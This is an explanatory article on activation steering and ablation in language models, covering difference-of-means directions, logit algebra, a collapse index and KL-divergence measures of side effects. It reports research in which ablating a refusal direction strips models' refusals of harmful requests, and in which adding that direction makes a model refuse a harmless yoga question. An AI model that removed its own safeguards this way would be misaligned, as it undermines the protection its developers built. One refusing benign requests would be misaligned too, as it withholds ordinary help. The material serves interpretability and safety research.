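# Steering and ablation directions that keep a language model's output close to the original

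## Steering directions, ablation and KL divergence

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the next word from those numbers. Steering edits the numbers partway through this computation. The edit usually involves one direction in the space of possible activations that tracks a property of the text, such as positive sentiment, formality, or whether the model is about to decline a request. Adding the direction tends to strengthen the property, and removing it tends to weaken it.

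The usual way to find a direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the property and one that does not, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. This takes little compute and often works, but on some models either the text breaks down into repetition or the behaviour hardly changes. A useful direction must produce the wanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the output close to what the unedited model would have written.

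### From activation to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, that vector has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to this total, a vector inserted at layer 10 is still part of the sum in later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

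Two steps turn the last activation into a prediction. The first is normalisation. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, write the version that the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families use, RMS normalisation, as

N(h) = G·h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

Here h is the activation, d is the number of its entries, and G rescales each entry by a fixed learned amount. Dividing by the root mean square discards the vector's length. Take a toy activation with two entries, (3, 4), and leave G out. Its root mean square is about 3.54, so it comes out as (0.85, 1.13). The activation (6, 8) is twice as long and comes out exactly the same. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root, which makes no practical difference.)

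The second step is the unembedding, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the normalised activation gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Under greedy decoding, the model emits the token with the highest score. Because the activation is normalised first, only its direction affects the choice of token at the end of the stack. Its length matters earlier in the stack, because adding a fixed vector changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

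### The difference of means

Sentiment makes a harmless worked example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote a one-line film review with gaps for an adjective and a verb, and filled the gaps either with positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or with negative ones (horrible, hated). They recorded the residual stream at the adjective in every review. If μ₊ is the mean activation over the positive reviews and μ₋ the mean over the negative ones, the difference of means is μ₊ − μ₋. Scaled to length one, it becomes

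u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

which is the raw direction, "raw" because nobody has corrected it yet.

Subtraction works because whatever the two sets have in common appears in both means and cancels. Both sets contain English sentences about a film, with the adjective in the same place. The remaining difference reflects sentiment and anything else that differs on average between the two sets, and subtraction cannot separate them.

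There is decent evidence that a direction found by taking the difference of means is more than an artefact of the method. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues compared it with directions from other procedures using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The difference of means had a cosine of 0.99 with the weights of a trained classifier and 0.95 with the first principal component of the data, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. They also tested whether the direction affects the output of a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, by swapping only the component along it between a positive and a negative review. The swap shifted the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 74% on template reviews and by 27.5% on real film reviews, so the direction still had an effect on ordinary text, but a much weaker one. A random direction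 shifted the gap by less than half a percent in both cases.

A direction averaged over many texts leaves out some of what distinguishes individual texts. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each told with a good and a bad outcome in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the differences between the representations of the positive and negative versions, when averaged within each tone or audience, lined up closely with one shared direction (median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975). But for individual pairs of texts, removing the shared direction left 83 to 91% of the length of the difference, and part of what remained varied systematically with tone and audience. Erasing the shared direction therefore removes what positive texts have in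 common on average, but does not erase sentiment.

### Adding a direction and ablating it

Additive steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + a·u.

The number a sets the strength. With the sentiment direction, a positive a pushes the text towards praise and a negative a towards complaint.

Directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − s(h·u)u.

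The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. When s = 1, the edit removes all of h's component along u, leaving a vector perpendicular to u. An s between 0 and 1 removes part of that component, and a negative s amplifies it.

A two-dimensional example shows how both edits change a vector. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let h = (5, 0). The component of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation at s = 1 subtracts 3u = (1.8, 2.4) and gives (3.2, −2.4), whose component along u is zero. Additive steering with a = 2 adds 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and gives (6.2, 1.6), whose component along u is 5. Ablation shortens the vector from length 5 to 4, and additive steering lengthens it to about 6.4. Norm-preserving edits rotate the vector instead, so its length stays the same.

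Additive steering adds the same vector to every activation, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall et al., 2024) lists this among the method's main limitations, because the same a can produce different amounts of the behaviour in different contexts. Ablation instead changes each activation in proportion to its component along u, and leaves it unchanged if that component is zero. How much ablation changes activations on ordinary text therefore depends on whether they have a component along u, which is an empirical question.

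### Where the methods came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

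A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of a steering direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and the other with a letter that did not, so most other differences cancelled out. The paper applied this method to seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models, including sycophancy and refusal. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, a model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

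In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. They chose among candidate directions partly by using a KL divergence filter to exclude those that disturbed the model too much otherwise.

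Refusal is a popular test case partly because it is convenient. Every safety-trained chat model refuses some requests, so results are comparable across families and sizes. Refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a string search can count over hundreds of answers. Steering can make refusal more or less likely, and harmless requests provide prompts on which nothing should change. Later groups kept the set-up. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues' setting for its case study. The claim that one direction suffices is more contested. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions as unsettled, and points out that success with additive steering alone does not show that a single direction can control refusal reliably. The concentration on refusal gives research on side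 effects plenty of comparable measurements, but only on one rather unusual behaviour.

### Two demands on a direction

A useful direction has to change the target behaviour and leave other output alone. Turner and colleagues tested for both. Their wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and had little effect on its predictions on unrelated sentences or its answers to factual questions. Steering film reviews towards the opposite sentiment had a larger side effect, raising a standard measure of disfluency to between 1.5 and 3 times its unsteered level.

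Steering more strongly can conflict with keeping the output close to the original. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded the text, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, so they restricted the range of multipliers. Stronger steering can also produce the behaviour on prompts where it isn't wanted. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering harder towards refusal makes a model refuse more benign prompts, whichever of several refusal-related directions is used.

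The extreme case is collapse, output that has degenerated into repetition or nonsense. Dang and Ngo give a specimen from Gemma-2-9B after ablation of a raw direction at the last layer:

> Here's the truth: Here Here Here...

About half of that model's prompts ended this way. The same recipe failed in the opposite way on Llama-3.2-3B, by under-firing, and most answers to the target prompts still opened as they would have without the edit. A string search for stock phrases is a poor way to detect collapse, because output that repeats "Here" contains no apology and is therefore counted as a success. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their string matching could not assess coherence.

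A single score can measure both how well a method steers and how well it preserves the quality of the answer. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the intended concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an unreadable answer scores zero even if it is full of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than every steering method they tried on two Gemma-2 models.

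### KL divergence

Requiring other output to stay identical word for word is too strict a test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a control experiment in which ablating a random direction at all 80 layers of a model changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions, while the behaviour under study persisted. A slight change in probabilities can swap one token for a near-equivalent, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Comparing finished texts therefore exaggerates small disturbances. It can also miss disturbances, since probabilities may shift considerably before the top-ranked token changes.

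The alternative is to compare the probabilities themselves. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P is the original model's distribution over the next token and Q the edited model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

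Suppose that after "The film was" a model has only two possible continuations, "good" with probability 0.8 and "long" with probability 0.2. An edit moves these to 0.7 and 0.3. Then

KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.107 − 0.081 ≈ 0.026 nats.

If the edit moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the same sum gives about 0.19 nats. The shift in probability is three times as large, but the divergence is more than seven times as large. If the edited model behaves like a collapsed model and puts 0.99 on "long", the divergence is about 3.2 nats. The divergence grows without bound as the edited model's probability for a token that the original favoured approaches zero.

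KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.028 nats for the first example and 0.22 for the second when measured from the edited distribution back to the original. The order makes little difference for small edits, but two figures are only comparable if both were computed in the same order.

In steering work, researchers usually average the KL divergence over a set of benign prompts, which are ordinary requests unrelated to the target behaviour. A KL limit is a ceiling on that average. It restricts only how much the edit changes the model's output on benign prompts. It doesn't require the edit to change the target behaviour, so an edit that does nothing meets the limit with a divergence of zero. On the target prompts, the edit is meant to cause a large divergence.

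## Why raw difference-of-means directions produce degenerate text

### What a raw direction contains besides the concept

Subtracting one mean activation from another cancels only what the two prompt sets share in equal amounts. In the last layer of a language model, most activations have a large component along one shared direction, whatever the text is about. If that component is, on average, somewhat larger or smaller for prompts that show the behaviour than for ordinary prompts, the difference becomes part of the raw direction.

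The overlap measures this share as the absolute cosine between the raw direction and the benign mean, which is the average activation on ordinary prompts that do not show the behaviour. For refusal directions in eight chat models, Dang and Ngo measured overlaps from 0.02 to 0.47. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,600 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.017, so the low end of that range is roughly what chance would give, and the high end is far above it. The overlap also depends on the concept. In Qwen2.5-3B it was 0.125 for refusal and 0.334 for happiness.

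The direction also picks up differences in topic and style, even when the prompt sets match closely. Dang and Ngo used short stories that conveyed happiness, sadness, anger or fear without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they took the mean activation over its stories and subtracted the mean over the other three emotions' stories, so both sides had the same genre and topics. Most of the directions affected the expected words, such as "joyful" and "delighted" for happiness. The angry direction mainly affected closing quotation marks, often after a question mark or an exclamation mark, because angry characters in these stories shout. Ablating it removed the shouted dialogue, but the stories expressed anger in the narration instead. A judge model rated them about as angry as before, and in Qwen2.5-7B the rate of angry words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred.

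The rest of a raw direction is noise. When the prompts come in pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the per-pair differences. If those differences point in many directions, they largely cancel and the average is short, so noise from the choice of pairs makes up a larger part of it. Scaling the average to length one enlarges that noise along with the rest of the vector.

### Agreement between individual differences

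*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found steering unreliable for many behaviours but did not settle why some were much worse than others. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether the agreement between individual activation differences predicts how reliably a vector steers. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each dataset, Braun averaged 250 activation differences at layer 13 of 32 and measured agreement as the mean cosine between each difference and the average. Braun then added the average to the model's activations on 500 other questions and measured how far this moved the gap between the logits of the two answers.

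Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, meaning the vector made the intended answer less likely. Steering backfired on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

The vector lengths show this cancellation. In the most steerable datasets, an individual difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, this ratio would be one divided by their mean cosine with the average, so ratios of two and four would correspond to mean cosines of 0.5 and 0.25. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so even in the most steerable datasets, the difference for a typical pair of prompts points well away from the average.

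More data removes some of the noise. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs, though less steerable datasets needed more pairs before the vector stabilized. A larger sample improves the estimate of the average difference, but it doesn't make the individual differences more alike.

Higher agreement between the differences doesn't guarantee better steering either. Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which put an instruction or worked examples before the question to strengthen the behaviour. With an instruction in front and no answer filled in, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs gave a nearly stable vector on most datasets, but no format steered clearly better than the others. A plausible reason is that the contrast between an encouraging and a discouraging instruction is much the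 same in every pair, so the agreement may reflect the instruction more than the behaviour. Braun acknowledges that all the tests used the original format, which may have favoured the vectors trained on it. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, so much of a raw direction reflects the phrasing of the prompts.

The thesis studies additive steering on one model with single-token answers, and its evidence is correlational. It explains fairly well why steering can have too little effect or backfire. But a single-token answer cannot degenerate into repetition, so explaining degenerate text requires working out how an edit changes the token scores at each generation step.

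### Ablation at the last layer is a bias on the logits

Dang and Ngo get such an account by making the edit after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. The last layer's attention has already been computed, so the edit can affect other token positions only through the token the model emits. The remaining calculation is short enough to do by hand.

The study covers eight instruction-tuned models (four Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma) with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the raw direction is the difference between the mean activations on 256 harmful requests and 256 ordinary instructions, read at the last token of the prompt. The researchers computed it for six calibration draws, each a different sample of prompts, to see how much the sample matters. They compared three edits: ablating the raw direction, ablating it after projecting out the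 benign mean, and ablating the raw direction with an offset. Each combination of model, edit and draw is a cell, which gives 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 cells. They developed the analysis on three of the models and wrote down their predictions for the other five before those models generated any text.

The derivation starts from the two steps that turn the last activation h into logits. The root mean square of h equals its length divided by √d, where d is the number of entries, so the logits are

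ℓ(h) = √d · W·G·h / ‖h‖.

The rescaling G and the unembedding W are both linear, so the subtraction in the ablated activation, h′ = h − s(h·u)u, passes straight through them:

ℓ(h′) = √d · [W·G·h − s(h·u) W·G·u] / ‖h′‖.

Two quantities make this easier to read. The footprint, f = W·G·u, has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and it depends on the direction but not on the text. The gate, κ = (h·u)/‖h‖, is the cosine between the activation and the direction, and it is a single number that changes from one token position to the next. With these,

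ℓ(h′) = (‖h‖/‖h′‖) · [ℓ(h) − s·√d·κ·f].

The factor in front is positive and the same for every token, so it cannot change which token has the highest score. Under greedy decoding, ablating a direction at the last layer therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed vector, scaled by the gate, from the logits.

This example reuses the toy vectors from the discussion of ablation above, u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). It leaves out G and has a vocabulary of two tokens, "good" with the unembedding row (2, 1) and "long" with the row (1.5, −1). The gate is 3/5 = 0.6 and √d is √2, about 1.41. The original logits are 2.83 for "good" and 2.12 for "long", so the model writes that the film was good. The footprint is 2.0 for "good" and 0.1 for "long". At full strength, the edit subtracts 1.41 × 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.70 from the logit for "good" and 0.08 from the logit for "long". This leaves 1.13 and 2.04,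 so the model now writes "long". Ablation also shortened the activation from 5 to 4, so the factor in front multiplies both logits by 5/4 = 1.25, which gives final logits of 1.41 and 2.55. Putting the ablated vector (3.2, −2.4) through the normalisation and the unembedding gives the same two numbers.

A direction's footprint determines which tokens it affects, and a direction that separates the two prompt sets well can still have a poor footprint. In three of the models, Dang and Ngo also tried a direction from a classifier that told target prompts from ordinary ones very accurately. Ablating it changed the behaviour less than ablating the raw direction did, because the classifier direction's footprint fell on tokens that had little to do with the behaviour.

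The paper checks its algebra by predicting the first token of each edited answer from stored activations and comparing it with the token the running model emitted. The two matched on 96.1% of prompts, with Gemma-2-9B the exception at 82%. The paper attributes this exception to the model's refusals returning later in the answer in a different form, but that doesn't obviously explain a mismatch on the first token. The gap is worth noting because the evidence about collapse comes from the same model.

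### How overlap makes the gate misfire

Ablation leaves an activation unchanged only if its gate is zero, regardless of the strength and footprint. An edit is therefore selective only if the gate is near zero on ordinary text and large on the target.

A raw direction that overlaps with the benign mean cannot meet this condition. Let m be the benign mean scaled to length one, and split each activation into a part along m and a remainder r at right angles to it. The gate splits in the same way:

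κ = (cosine between h and m) × (u·m) + (u·r)/‖h‖.

Over ordinary prompts, the second term averages to zero because the remainders cancel around their mean. The first term doesn't average to zero because ordinary activations point roughly along m, which gives their average gate a magnitude close to the overlap. Dang and Ngo call this the benign floor.

Ordinary activations align more closely with the benign mean in some models than in others. In Gemma-2-9B, the overlap was 0.47 and the average gate on ordinary prompts was 0.44. Dividing the gate's magnitude by the overlap implies an average cosine of about 0.93 between ordinary activations and the benign mean. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 0.44 and −0.28, which give a cosine of only 0.64. The paper claims that this cosine is near one for all ordinary activations, which is too strong for Llama-3.2-3B, although a gate of −0.28 is still far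 from zero.

The minus sign helps explain why one defect can produce two opposite failures. For example, two hypothetical models might both have a benign mean of (10, 0). In model A, the target prompts lie further along the shared direction than ordinary prompts do, and in model B they lie less far along it.

| | Target mean | Raw direction | Gate at benign mean | Gate at target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
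| Model A | (13, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Model B | (7, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The overlap is 0.6 in both models. In model A, the floor adds to the gate on target prompts, and ablation strongly affects both target prompts and ordinary text. In model B, the floor cancels most of the gate on target prompts, so ablation barely affects the behaviour it should remove. It also disturbs ordinary text in the reverse direction, raising the scores of the tokens it should suppress. The direction (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the benign mean, has a gate of zero at the benign mean in both models and gates of 0.29 and 0.50 at the two target means.

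Of the real models, Gemma-2-9B resembles model A, with average gates of 0.44 on ordinary prompts and 0.68 on target prompts, and it is the model that collapses. Llama-3.2-3B resembles model B, with −0.28 and 0.32, and it under-fires. Dang and Ngo attribute under-firing to the vector's fixed length, since a unit vector that lies partly along the benign mean has less length left for separating the prompt sets. This explains a small part of the loss here. With the benign mean projected out, the gate on target prompts in Llama-3.2-3B is 0.58. An overlap of 0.44 leaves √(1 − 0.44²), or about 90%, of the vector's length, which would lower the gate only to 0.52. The rest of the drop, from 0.52 to 0.32, comes from the negative floor.

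Raising the strength to correct under-firing multiplies the bias on ordinary text by the same factor as the bias on the target. Some behaviours may therefore be impossible to remove cleanly at any strength, because the gate on the target is small along every direction that leaves ordinary text alone. Emotional tone seems to be one of them. Even with the benign mean projected out, ablating an emotion at three times full strength removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the share of stories that a judge assigned to that emotion by only 19 points. The same edits substantially rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated questions.

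In the three models that Dang and Ngo examined, the shared direction was nearly at right angles to the first principal component, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.22. The two are easy to confuse, but the shared direction is the mean of the benign activations, while the principal component is the direction along which activations vary most around their mean. The raw direction had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.99 with the principal component, so removing that component to get a cleaner direction would remove most of the raw direction. A few unusually large entries in the activations do not explain the raw direction's overlap with the benign mean. The ten largest entries held 35% of the mean vector's energy (its squared length) in Qwen2.5-7B, where the overlap was tiny, and 13% in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 0.33.

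### The collapse index

When the gate is not near zero, the edit changes the logits. Whether the text breaks down depends on how much this bias varies across tokens compared with the original logits. A relatively small bias only reorders a few tokens that were nearly tied. But if the bias varies more than the original logits do, it largely determines which token scores highest. Because the footprint is the same at every step, the same few tokens then keep scoring highest regardless of the preceding text.

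Dang and Ngo turn this comparison into a number, the collapse index:

β = s · √d · |κ| · σ_footprint / σ_logits.

Each σ is a standard deviation across the vocabulary. The numerator is the spread of the footprint, which acts as a bias on the logits, and the denominator is the spread of the original logits.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has 3,600 entries per activation, so √d = 60, and let σ_footprint = 0.1, σ_logits = 2 and s = 1. On a text where the gate is 0.35, the bias has a spread of 60 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 2.1, and the index is 2.1/2 = 1.05. On a text where the gate is 0.05, the spread is 0.3 and the index is 0.15. The same edit, with the same footprint and strength, would overwhelm the model's original logits on the first text and have little effect on the second. A random direction in this model would typically have a gate of around 1/60 and an index of 0.05, which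 fits Dang and Ngo's finding that ablating random directions caused no collapse in the three models where they tried it.

At full strength, 6 of the 144 cells had an index above 1 when averaged over target prompts. All six were Gemma-2-9B with the raw direction, one for each calibration draw, and their mean index was 1.03. On average, 49.8% of their outputs collapsed, according to a test that flags text as repetitive if it compresses unusually well. In the other 138 cells, the index was at most 0.90, and the collapse rate averaged 0.6% and never exceeded 4.2%.

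This clean split compares only one model with seven others. The six cells repeat one case with different calibration prompts, so they are evidence that the result is stable in Gemma-2-9B, but not that other models would break at the same value. The paper places the threshold only between 0.90 and 1.03. Across all the cells, the index does not rank collapse rates correctly (the rank correlation is −0.22), because there is almost no collapse below the threshold.

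The threshold looks even less sharp when the strength is varied in Gemma-2-9B. The index is proportional to the strength. At half strength, the raw direction has an average index of about 0.51, and 1% of outputs collapsed. At three quarters strength, the average index is about 0.77, still well below 1, but 20% collapsed. At 1.25 times full strength, 83% collapsed. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a higher average index of 0.90 at full strength, yet only 1% of its outputs collapsed.

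Averaging may explain part of this, because each prompt has its own gate and so its own index. If each output collapses when its own index passes 1, an average near 1 should break about half of the outputs, and a lower average should still break those with the highest indices. The figures for Gemma-2-9B fit that reading, but those for Gemma-2-2B fit only if its prompts differ much less from one another. The standard deviation is also a rough measure because it covers the whole vocabulary, while the next token depends on whether the tokens the footprint raises most overtake the few at the top of the model's ranking. The index looks useful as a warning sign, and a value approaching 1 is a reason to read the output, but a value of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the text is coherent.

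The footprint also suggests what collapsed text will look like. In Gemma-2-9B, the tokens that ablation promotes most include "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", strings from code and web pages that don't belong in an ordinary answer. The sample quoted earlier, however, repeats the everyday word "Here". When the index is just above 1, the model's own scores still affect which token is chosen, so the likely winners are tokens that do passably in both those scores and the footprint. Stronger edits made Gemma-2-9B loop in a different way. When Dang and Ngo ablated raw emotion directions at three times full strength, the model got stuck repeating emotion words. This repetition alone raised their average rate by 470%, although the edit was meant to remove them.

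On ordinary prompts the index measures milder damage. Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.56 there with the raw direction, enough to reword many answers without breaking them. When Dang and Ngo projected out the benign mean, the index fell, and the size of the drop across the eight models had a correlation of 0.98 with how many ordinary answers the correction preserved. The index itself had a correlation of only 0.39 with how many answers changed, because some models' wording shifts more easily than others' under any disturbance.

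### Sampling, additive steering and earlier layers

The derivation assumes greedy decoding, where the factor ‖h‖/‖h′‖ drops out. When a model samples its next token instead, the factor multiplies every logit, which acts like a lower temperature and makes sampling less varied. At Gemma-2-9B's average gate of 0.68 on target prompts, full-strength ablation multiplies the logits by about 1.36, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.73. The same factor changes the KL divergence.

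Dang and Ngo make no claim about additive steering, but the same algebra is easy to repeat at the last layer. Adding a·u to the activation gives

ℓ(h + a·u) = (‖h‖/‖h + a·u‖) · [ℓ(h) + (a·√d/‖h‖) · f].

Adding a raw difference-of-means vector still shifts the model's output tokens, and nothing limits the edit to the target text. The strength of the edit depends only on the vector's length relative to the activation, so ordinary text is pushed as hard as the target, however much either overlaps with the direction. Projecting out the benign mean would change which tokens shift, but the edit would still apply to ordinary text.

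In practice, people mostly add vectors at earlier layers. Later layers then process the sum, attention carries it to other positions, and no formula of this kind exists. Experiments suggest that the vector's length relative to the activation is what makes the text degenerate. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested how well steering holds up by subtracting a difference-of-means direction from models that various methods had steered towards a concept. The subtracted vector ranged from zero to twice the length of the activation. At twice the length, both the concept and the fluency of the replies had fallen to nearly zero for every method. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated text steered towards emotional styles. Clarity held up to a strength of about 0.15 and then declined, and the right setting differed between emotions.

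Additive steering at moderate strengths can do little damage to the text, even in the Gemma-2-9B chat model, whose output collapses under last-layer ablation. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a direction for explanation by analogy at strength 1.0 raised the rated quality of the model's analogies from 2.74 to 3.53. On creative writing prompts that did not call for analogies, the steered text was slightly longer and remained fluent. Random vectors of the same length had no measurable effect on the ratings. (Strengths of 0.15 and 1.0 in different papers are not comparable, because they multiply vectors of different lengths.) Collapse therefore depends on the combination of model, direction and type of edit, and the last-layer result doesn't show that Gemma-2-9B is fragile under steering in general.

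### One vector, several behaviours

At the last layer, lengthening a vector adds more of the same effect, which supports the assumption made so far that a longer vector produces more of the same behaviour until the text breaks. Earlier in the network, a longer vector may produce a different behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. At each length, the vector steers the model only towards that length's task.

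In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. Both experiments test the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction. Hewitt's vectors violate both parts of its usual interpretation, that a longer vector means a more intense concept and that a sum of vectors means both concepts at once.

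Hewitt sees no reason to regard a mean of activations in a high-dimensional space as more natural than a trained vector. He found his own vectors by gradient descent, training them to produce the behaviour he wanted, with a KL term in the objective to limit side effects. He anticipates the objection that this makes them artificial, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's own activations and nobody optimised it to produce strange behaviour. He asks anyone who objects to define naturalness precisely enough to exclude his examples. He allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really be linear.

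The experiments prove that lengthening a vector can do something other than strengthen its original effect. They don't estimate how often this happens with raw directions, and the sentiment, refusal and analogy directions described so far mostly act as their labels suggest over a useful range of strengths. But no theorem guarantees that they will keep doing so outside the tested range, so a direction that passes a check on benign prompts at one strength needs to be checked again at the next.

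## How damage to the output is measured

There are several ways to check an edit on benign prompts, and an edit that passes one check may fail another badly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers usually look for side effects only after steering, using a few metrics they picked by hand. They can therefore miss side effects that those metrics don't measure.

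### KL on the first token

The method that takes the least compute is to run the original and edited models once on each benign prompt and compute the KL divergence between their distributions over the first token of the answer. This requires no text generation, so a researcher can screen hundreds of candidate directions.

This measure is weak because it covers only one position, and probably an untypical one. Many answers open with a stock word such as "The" or "Here". When one token has nearly all the probability, a modest shift in the scores barely changes the probabilities, but the same shift can matter a few words later, where several continuations are plausible.

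For five models, Dang and Ngo calculated how often ablating the raw direction changes the top-ranked first token on ordinary prompts. They also generated full answers and counted how many the edit had substantially changed. These counts give an idea of the gap between first-token and full-answer changes, although Dang and Ngo did not compute KL.

| Model | First tokens changed | Answers rewritten |
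|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 87.5% |

The number of changed first tokens is also a poor indicator of which model's output is damaged more. Llama-3.2-3B has three times as many changed first tokens as Qwen2.5-3B, but fewer rewritten answers.

### Drift over a whole answer

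Part of the gap arises because these edits act at every token, so a small disturbance has many chances to change a long answer. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text. If an edit has a 1% chance of changing the top token at each position, the chance of at least one change in a 256-token answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

The disturbance can also change size during generation. Dang and Ngo found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, ordinary activations have a different average position along the raw direction during generation than at the end of the prompt, where a first-token check is made. When the edit is at an earlier layer, later tokens also attend to activations that the edit has altered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steered activations drifting away from natural ones as the edit accumulates across tokens, with repetitive text as one result.

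*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of this build-up. It trained a classifier to tell which of several steered models had written a text. The classifier's accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. But a late activation also carries information about everything written before it, so accuracy could rise even if the edit disturbed every token equally.

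Divergence does not always grow as a response gets longer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had changed models' token probabilities on competition mathematics, using a symmetric relative of KL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had spikes throughout. Steering may not follow the same pattern, since fine-tuning changes the weights, but the result is still a reason to distrust averages, because they can hide such spikes.

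Measuring the whole answer requires a sum over its tokens. With P for the original model and Q for the edited one, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the sequence KL as

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)],

where Qₜ and Pₜ are the two models' distributions for token t after the same preceding text, and the expectation E runs over texts written by the edited model. In practice, the edited model writes a set of answers, the original model reads them, and the researcher averages the sums.

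A small average KL divergence per token can add up to a large difference over a whole answer. An average of 0.01 nats comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, at which point the edited model typically gives its own answers about e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability that the original gives them. The same average could also come from two tokens with 1 nat each and 198 with none, so it helps to report the largest values next to the mean.

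### Which distribution comes first

The sequence KL above puts the edited model first, whereas the earlier definition puts the original first. The order determines which kind of damage produces a large KL.

Suppose the original model gives "good" a probability of 0.7, "long" almost 0.3, and an unrelated string such as "EconPapers" one in a million. One edit raises "EconPapers" to about 0.1 and shrinks the other two in proportion. Another edit leaves "EconPapers" unchanged but cuts "long" to one in a million.

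| Edit | Original first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a stray token | 0.11 nats | 1.06 nats |
| Drops a normal option | 3.53 nats | 0.36 nats |

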